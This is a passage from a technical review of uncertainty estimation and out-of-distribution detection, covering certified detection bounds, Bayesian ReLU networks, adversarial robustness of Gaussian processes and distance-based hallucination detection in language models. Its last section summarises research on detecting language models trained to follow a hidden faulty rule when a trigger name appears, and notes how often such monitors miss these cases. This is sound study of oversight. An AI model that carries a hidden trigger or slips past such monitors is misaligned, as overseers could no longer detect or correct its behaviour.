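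The table shows their results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar set. Each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.01, which is hardly visible. A guaranteed value of 0 means no bound is available.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0 |
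| GOOD, hardest fifth exempt | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.434 |
| ProoD, small network alone | – | 0.726 | 0.656 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.533 |

ProoD keeps the classifier's accuracy and nearly all of its ordinary detection performance, but its guarantee is modest. A guaranteed AUROC of 0.533 means that just over half of the familiar–unfamiliar pairs are certain to stay in the right order. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the guaranteed AUROC on house numbers was only 0.197. Meinke and colleagues also report that no current method, including theirs, could give a useful bound on the share of unfamiliar images accepted at a fixed threshold, which a user would most want to know. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to familiar images, and like GOOD and CCU, ProoD needs a suitable collection of unfamiliar images for training.

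In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) remove the need for special training or architecture. They certify detection when the Euclidean (L2) size of the whole change to an image is limited, rather than the change to each pixel.

### What Bayesian layers guarantee far away

Putting a probability distribution on the weights of a ReLU network can also limit its overconfidence far from the data, without using densities. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a normal distribution on the weights of a two-class network. The confidence then depends on m/√(1 + πv/8), where m is the mean logit and v its variance. Far from the data, m grows in proportion to distance and v in proportion to its square, so the ratio, and therefore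 the confidence, approaches a constant. They prove that a distribution over the last layer's weights is enough. This method doesn't move the decision boundary, so accuracy stays the same.

However, the constant can be high. More uncertainty about the weights lowers it, but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

Confidence falls all the way to uniform only if the variance grows faster than the square of the distance. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) achieves this by adding a GP to a trained Bayesian network. The GP's kernel corresponds to infinitely many ReLU units spaced along each input axis. Inputs further out activate more of these units, so the variance grows with the cube of the distance. The GP has zero mean and almost no variance near the data, so it barely changes the network's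 predictions there.

The table illustrates both results for a mean logit of 2t at distance t. The Bayesian layer has a variance of t², and the GP adds 0.01t³.

| Distance t | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer | With the GP added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| 100 | 100% | 96% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 96% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 96% | 58% |

The GP result covers any number of classes, but the proof replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights and uses an approximate formula for the class probabilities. As the table suggests, the limit it describes can be very far from the data. To have an effect at ordinary distances, Kristiadi and colleagues also applied the kernel to the features at each layer. For networks trained on handwritten digits, this reduced the share of unfamiliar images that were accepted from 24.8%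 to 3.9%, averaged over five unfamiliar sets. For CIFAR-10, the share fell only from 29.8% to 29.6%. Tuning the kernel on artificial noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 24.2% but made calibration on familiar images slightly worse.

The far limit matters more for inputs like time, which has no fixed range, than for pixel values, which do. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) predicts a patient's condition at future dates, and its models already show their limiting behaviour a few years beyond the last observation.

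Density methods can also have a guarantee far from the data. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how cells respond to interventions, relies on a theorem that the density of a ReLU network's features tends to zero as almost any input is scaled up. The theorem requires features that keep growing with the input, so it does not cover detectors that divide each feature vector by its length, such as Mahalanobis++.

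### Small deliberate changes

Researchers had early reason to hope that kernels would resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool a model. A linear score adds up many tiny effects, so if it gives each of 3,072 pixel values a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, changing every value by 0.01 can move the score by 3.1. The same change moves the image by a distance of only 0.55, which can change an RBF score with a length-scale of 5 by at most 0.07. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy reported that simple RBF networks usually had low confidence when adversarial examples fooled them. Bradshaw and colleagues in 2017 and Grosse and colleagues in 2018 studied whether GPs had similar advantages, but *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) classes both studies as heuristic, meaning they offered no proof.

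The argument also fails when the kernel acts on a network's features, since a small change to the input can move the features a long way. SNGP's upper bound on feature distance is meant to limit this movement, but with the usual cap it is far too loose to help.

Another approach was to let the classifier process adversarial examples and use a distance score to detect them. An altered image may look normal to a person but have features unlike those of its predicted class. Feinman and colleagues used a kernel density estimate of the features for this in 2017, and Lee and colleagues proposed their Mahalanobis detector for both adversarial and unfamiliar images. Attackers who know which detector a system uses have often defeated it.

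Test results on known kinds of altered images are therefore weak evidence of security, and even those results are often poor. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tested 16 post-hoc detectors and found all of them inadequate. It also found that detectors tend to do well on either adversarial images or natural unfamiliar ones, but rarely on both.

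*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) measures how quickly ordinary scores fail and how much a simple defence recovers. The defence, ROSS, makes 25 noisy copies of an input, scores each one and takes the median, which a few extreme scores can't move far. It then raises the score of inputs that already look familiar if their 25 scores agree closely. The table gives average AUROCs for CIFAR-10 networks when unfamiliar images are deliberately changed to look familiar. Pixel values run from 0 to 255. fDBD is the score based on distance to the decision boundaries.

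| Largest change per pixel value | Softmax | fDBD | fDBD with ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.578 | 0.695 | 0.810 |
| 4 | 0.251 | 0.435 | 0.746 |
| 8 | 0.038 | 0.179 | 0.588 |

A change of 8 levels out of 255 can reverse the softmax ranking almost completely. ROSS helps a great deal, but it has no certificate. The main tests attacked the underlying score rather than the complete defence, so ROSS's real resistance may be lower.

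### Certified bounds for Gaussian processes

A stability guarantee is easier to prove for a GP applied directly to the input. The GP's mean prediction is a weighted sum of kernel scores, and an RBF score changes by at most 0.61/l per unit of distance. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 20 and l is 5, the earlier change of 0.01 per pixel value can move the prediction by at most 1.3. A longer length-scale tightens this limit but also lowers the variance for unfamiliar inputs, which makes them harder to detect.

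In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019) bound the lowest and highest class probability that a Gaussian process (GP) classifier can give anywhere in a region around a test input. If the bounds show that the predicted class remains the most probable throughout the region, no change to the input within that region can alter the prediction. They tested the method on artificial two-dimensional data, spam messages and part of a handwritten-digit dataset, and found that GPs were more robust when the approximation used to train them was more accurate.

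Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, prove a single bound for the whole input space. It limits an attacker's ability to turn one confident classification into a different confident one. The bound does not cover changes that only make the model unsure, but a user can handle those by referring the input to a person.

These bounds don't carry over to deep kernels, because a guarantee for the GP layer is useful only with a tight bound on how much the network beneath it can amplify a small change in its input. Research on robustness guarantees for GPs has also grown slowly, and *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) still describes them as relatively underexplored.

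### What recent guarantees require

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) applies the same reasoning to networks that are already trained. If the winning logit leads by 2 and the gap can shrink by at most 4 per unit of distance, no change to the input smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer. Some networks are designed with a known limit on how fast the gap can shrink. For others, the detector has to assume a limit, and the certificate is valid only for inputs where the true rate does not exceed it. The paper therefore reports the share of adversarial examples for which the certificate holds.

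Putting a provable limit on a network's sensitivity may make it worse at detecting anomalies. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) compares a detector for numerical tables with a version that has such a limit. The limit held for every test point outside the learned ranges, but the average AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.851. The version without the limit remains the default.

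A guarantee may also limit only one kind of error. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies a detector that keeps learning from the inputs it receives and has a certified limit on false alarms. The limit held even when an adversary controlled the unfamiliar inputs, but the detector then caught almost none of them.

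## How distance methods fare on language models

A language model writes text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one to add to the text. Each step resembles image classification, but an answer can take hundreds of steps and most questions have many acceptable answers, so there is no short list of classes whose means a detector could measure distances to.

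The simplest confidence score is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This score shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 95%, a 20-token answer scores 36% and a 100-token answer scores 0.6%. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging the tokens' log probabilities, and a low perplexity means high confidence. Neither score compares the text with training data.

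### Which features, and distance to what

Every layer of a language model computes a vector for each token, called its hidden state. Distance methods use these vectors in place of a classifier's features. Applying a distance method requires choosing a layer and then turning a varying number of vectors into one score, most simply by averaging them.

A distance method can score either the tokens of the prompt or those of the answer. A prompt score measures how unfamiliar the request is. It is available before the model writes anything, but it is the same for every answer to that request. An answer score can separate good answers from bad ones. It also reflects the prompt, because the model uses the prompt to compute the answer's hidden states.

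Choosing the reference data is harder. An image classifier has a training set of known size, and a detector can store its features. A general-purpose language model is trained on a large part of the public internet, and its developer usually keeps the exact collection private. Even with full access, closeness to that collection might mean little. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova et al., 2025) points out that a model's performance on its own pretraining data would vary and could be poor for some tasks. In practice, these methods therefore measure distance to a chosen reference set, and the score depends heavily on what that set contains.

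### Early success with unfamiliar documents

The first strong results came from models trained for a single task, for which reference data was easy to choose. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. When given CNN articles, the model sometimes produced the summary "All images are copyrighted".

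They averaged the article's hidden states from the last layer of the model's encoder, which reads the input, and the summary's hidden states from the last layer of its decoder, which writes the output. They then fitted one Gaussian to the averages for 10,000 training articles and another to the averages for the matching human-written summaries. For the relative score, they subtracted the distance under a background Gaussian fitted to C4, a large collection of web pages. For summaries, they fitted the background Gaussian to the model's own summaries of those pages, which need no human labels and may show the faults that unfamiliar text causes.

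The table gives AUROCs for detecting text from other sources. The last row shows results for a simple classifier trained to separate BBC articles from web pages.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 other news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, article | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, article | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
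| Mahalanobis, summary | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, summary | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Classifier, article | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than chance at flagging CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model was more confident about them than about BBC articles. Distance worked far better, especially when measured on the summaries. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because a failed summary, such as repeated or irrelevant text, looks very different from a human one. For an English–French translation model, distance measured on the prompt usually worked better than distance measured on the output.

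The relative score and the classifier had an advantage because both used web pages as examples of other text, and a large web collection probably contains news articles similar to the test articles. The plain Mahalanobis score on summaries reached 0.944 on the hardest set without this advantage.

Every method failed on legal text in the translation test, where the relative prompt score had an AUROC of 0.389. The legal test set shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, so it may have been labeled unfamiliar without actually being so.

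A good summary of a CNN article may still be useful, so Ren and colleagues also studied selective generation, in which the model answers only when it is likely to do well. Perplexity was a reasonable guide to quality on BBC articles, but combining it with the distance score worked much better on articles from elsewhere. The relative score suited this purpose better than the classifier did because it placed other news articles between BBC articles and chat dialogues, whereas the classifier gave those articles and dialogues similar scores.

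Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, also found that density scores often beat deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with much less computation. But these scores have done badly at detecting whether an answer is true, which is what chatbot users mostly want to know.

### Measuring distance token by token

In their 2025 study, Vazhentsev and colleagues tested distance scores on two general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. They used eleven datasets covering summaries, medical questions, school mathematics and multiple-choice exams. They measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio, a version of the selective-prediction score in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, rescaled so that random rejection scores 0 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

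With hidden states averaged over the whole answer, three density methods (Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and robust density estimation) mostly scored close to zero or below. The exception was the mathematics dataset, where they still did no better than the probability of the answer.

Averaging can hide unusual tokens. Suppose the hidden state is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1 in the reference data, and an answer has two tokens, at 3 and −3. Their average is 0, so the answer looks perfectly typical, although each token is three standard deviations out. Measuring the squared distance first and averaging afterwards gives 9. The new method uses this order:

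1. Let the model answer a set of training prompts, and grade each answer.
2. Keep only the tokens of good answers, and compute the mean and covariance of their hidden states at every layer.
3. For a new answer, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of every token at every layer, then average over the tokens. This leaves one number per layer.
4. Compress these numbers to ten and feed them to a linear regression that predicts the quality of the answer. The regression learns from graded answers that played no part in step 2.

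The relative version also subtracts a background distance at each layer. The regression can take the probability of the answer as an extra input.

Even without the regression, distances measured token by token beat distances measured on averaged hidden states on every dataset but one, usually with states from the middle layers. Step 2, which restricts the reference set to good answers, raised the score by 0.2 to 0.3 on medical questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

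The table gives prediction rejection ratios for Llama on five datasets. Semantic entropy samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. SAPLMA is a small network trained directly on the hidden states to predict whether an answer is true.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Science questions (SciQ) | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Mathematics (GSM8k) | Exams (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.277 | 0.582 | 0.687 | 0.380 | 0.405 |
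| Semantic entropy | 0.171 | 0.466 | 0.669 | 0.424 | 0.220 |
| SAPLMA | 0.112 | 0.388 | 0.522 | 0.598 | 0.481 |
| Regression on relative distances | 0.251 | 0.542 | 0.394 | 0.606 | 0.504 |
| Same, with probability added | 0.353 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.642 | 0.816 |

The combined method had the best average rank of the 14 compared on Llama. But on three of the five datasets in the table, the regression on distances alone did worse than the answer's probability, which needs no training. On trivia it did much worse. Distance seems to work best here as a supplement to probability. Labels alone can't explain the gains, because SAPLMA had labels too and did worse than the distance regression on four of the five datasets. The combined method failed on summaries of CNN articles when the measure was factual consistency, scoring 0.016 against 0.242 for perplexity.

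On a separate task, flagging false claims in long answers by a Mistral model, the distance regression had an AUROC of 0.647. The best existing score, claim-conditioned probability, reached 0.716. It is based on whether the other tokens to which the model assigned high probability would contradict the one it generated. Combining the distance regression with claim-conditioned probability gave 0.750.

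The method added only 5% to 8% to the time needed to produce an answer, whereas methods that sample several answers added 315% to 700%. On most datasets, it worked nearly as well with a few hundred graded answers as with several thousand.

The regression is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, but it is less reliable on kinds of task it was not trained on. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on the other datasets and tested it on TruthfulQA, the combined method fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below the 0.277 for answer probability. A more cautious combination, which merges the rankings from the two scores instead of putting both into one regression, did better at 0.283. Lysogorskiy and colleagues similarly cautioned that learned error predictors for atoms can be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

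### The 2026 comparison of 46 estimators

The largest test on hallucinations is by Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* A hallucination, in their definition, is a statement without support in the evidence that the model should have relied on. They compared 46 uncertainty estimators on four tasks:

- In RAGTruth, the model works from a supplied text, and human annotators marked every passage in its answers that the text does not support.
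- PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions based on Wikipedia.
- LongWiki asks for long answers, and a larger language model checks each claim against Wikipedia.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about invented things, and the right response is to say that they are unknown.

The comparison covered 12 combinations of task and model, using Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. The Mahalanobis and Relative Mahalanobis scores were each among the five worst estimators in 10 of the 12 combinations, and robust density estimation was among them in 7. The table gives AUROCs for telling bad answers from good ones, averaged over the three models. Kernel language entropy is a sampling method described below.

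| Estimator | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

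No estimator was reliable everywhere. The ranking of the estimators changed almost completely from task to task, with a Kendall rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13. One of the more stable findings was that the distance scores failed.

Agnimo and colleagues explain the result by pointing out that a density score measures how typical an answer is, and typical answers can be false. The model itself produced the hallucinated answer, so that answer can be entirely typical of what the model writes. They add that the result may depend on the reference data, the layer and the dimensionality-reduction method, and they advise against using these scores by default without checking them on the task at hand.

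The paper's explanation would predict scores near 0.5, but many were far below it, which means bad answers looked more typical than good ones. The reference data may be one reason. The detectors learned what is typical from 1,000 examples of each task, and the paper doesn't mention selecting only correct answers. The models were wrong most of the time. For example, Llama 2 7B accepted the false premise in 96% of the NonExistentRefusal test questions. If the reference answers were similar, most of them were hallucinations, and a correct refusal would have looked atypical.

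Answer length may be another reason. In RAGTruth, longer answers contained more hallucinations. For Llama 2 13B, the share of answers with at least one hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest, and counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the uncertainty estimators. But an average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few. If tokens varied independently, the average over 200 of them would typically lie half as far from the centre as the average over 50, so long answers would look more typical just because they are long.

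On NonExistentRefusal, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.18 for Llama 2 7B and 0.60 for Llama 2 13B. Reversing the score would improve the result for the 7B model but worsen it for the 13B model, so it is not a reliable fix.

The Gaussians were probably poorly fitted too, because these models have at least 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, and 1,000 averaged answers are too few to estimate a covariance matrix of that size. Agnimo and colleagues also tested a hybrid that ranks each answer against the training answers, once by distance and once by perplexity, and averages the two ranks. It scored the same as perplexity alone on all four tasks, to two decimal places. This would happen if a poor fit placed nearly every test answer further out than all the training answers, giving them the same top rank for distance. Robust density estimation reduces the number of dimensions first, which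 may be why it did slightly better.

The result also may not apply to other models. Agnimo and colleagues used these three because RAGTruth has human annotations only for a fixed set of answers from older models, and these were the three small ones with open weights. All three date from 2023, and current models are much larger and make fewer errors of this kind. It is not known whether distance works any better on current models, and most users can't test this because computing distance scores requires the hidden states, while the providers of most leading models release only text.

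### Why the two results are compatible

The 2025 gains are consistent with the 2026 failure, since the two studies agree wherever they tested the same thing. Both found that Mahalanobis distance on averaged hidden states is close to useless, or worse, for spotting false answers. The version that worked differs in three ways. It measures each token separately, which also gives it far more vectors for estimating a covariance. It builds its reference set from good answers only. It also uses a regression fitted to graded answers to determine which layers matter and in which direction.

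The last two need labels. A large distance from all earlier answers indicates an unusual answer, but a large distance from *correct* earlier answers is closer to what the user wants to know. A regression can also make even a reversed score useful by giving it a negative weight. However, distance methods were originally attractive because they needed no examples of failure, and using labels gives up that advantage. This may be worthwhile for a company that runs one fixed task and can grade a few hundred answers. It is less attractive for an open-ended chatbot, where the next question may resemble none of the graded ones.

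### Kernels that compare answers with each other

Some methods for language models use a kernel without measuring any distance to data. Kernel language entropy is the main example. In the 2026 comparison, it worked as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Use a separate model to judge how strongly each answer implies each of the others, and treat the results as the strengths of links in a network of ten points.
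3. Turn the network into a 10 × 10 kernel matrix in which closely linked answers are similar, scaled so that its eigenvalues add up to 1.
4. Compute −(λ₁ log λ₁ + … + λ₁₀ log λ₁₀) from the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ₁₀. A high value means that the answers disagree.

With the settings in that comparison, ten unrelated answers score 2.3 and ten answers with the same meaning score 1.3. The method resembles a deep ensemble more than a Gaussian process because it measures disagreement. Like an ensemble, it can't flag errors that are consistent. A model that repeats one false answer ten times gets the lowest possible score, however little its training data covered the subject. This is consistent with the method's results, which were good on short factual questions and no better than guessing on questions about invented things.

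Another kernel method measures distance, but only to the prompt. *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG* (Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that retrieve documents and give them to the model along with the question. The supplied text is a natural reference set, and it changes with every question. The paper's score, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the hidden states of the prompt's tokens with those of the answer's tokens. The square of this score is the average kernel similarity within the prompt, plus the average within the answer, minus twice the average between the two. If all three averages are 0.5, the square is 0. If the average between prompt and answer drops to 0.2, the square rises to 0.6, which suggests that the answer contains something the documents do not.

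The method uses the hidden states from at most six attention heads, which are small parts of a layer, chosen using labelled examples. On Mistral 7B, it had an AUROC of 0.69 on question answering from RAGTruth, 0.60 on summaries of news and 0.93 on questions about Wikipedia passages. This was about level with the best competing methods, which reached 0.68, 0.60 and 0.92. It did less well on two datasets with shorter texts. The method stayed competitive when Oblovatny and colleagues chose the heads without labels for the actual task, using a public dataset of sentence pairs that agree or contradict each other instead. An answer that reuses the words of a document but reverses its meaning could presumably still go undetected.

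### Flagging unusual behaviour inside a model

Researchers can also use distance on hidden states to check whether a model is working in its usual way. A model might learn to give answers that please its supervisors for reasons they don't know about. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch this without knowing the reason in advance. It records the model's internal activity on trusted examples and flags later activity that differs from it.

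*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced a test of the idea using models trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was Bob. The detector, a Mahalanobis distance fitted only to easy questions with Alice, had to distinguish hard questions with Bob from hard questions with Alice. This setup assumes that people can vouch for a model's behaviour only on easy cases.

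Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, pointed out that a detector could succeed in this design merely by recognizing that the name was not Alice. They replaced the two names with 16 of each kind and used different names for fitting and testing. Detection became harder on most tasks, so the earlier detectors had probably relied on the names to some extent.

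In the new version, the Mahalanobis distance on hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, but scores varied widely between tasks. The table gives AUROCs averaged over all the detectors tested.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Population of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

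The best detectors were perfect on addition, but the average detector did no better than chance on sentiment, even though Llama had clearly learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. Detectors did well only where a straight boundary could separate the two kinds of hidden state, and this was also true of more elaborate detectors. Results for the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for a nearest-neighbour method, and at 0.99 with those for a method that first breaks the hidden states into simpler components. Johnston and colleagues conclude that most detectors based on hidden states make the same distinctions.

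The detector on Mistral did slightly better on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (0.828) than on those where it gave a wrong one (0.790), so it was evidently not responding to the error itself. That may be desirable, since it is useful to catch a model following a faulty rule before the rule produces a mistake. But it could also mean that the detector still responds to something about the prompt.

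A detector with a score of 0.816 would miss many anomalous answers in practice. If the anomaly scores of normal and anomalous answers are both normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that flags 5% of the normal answers catches only about 35% of the anomalous ones. Access to unlabelled examples from the test setting helped, and one method that used them reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Such a method would suit a developer who can collect suspicious cases over time, but it would not suit a developer who has to catch the first case.

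Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models. Johnston and colleagues can't tell from two models whether this is a trend. If it is, it would contradict a 2022 result by Bai and colleagues, who found that anomalies were easier to detect in larger models. Johnston and colleagues think these detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and more realistic tests.
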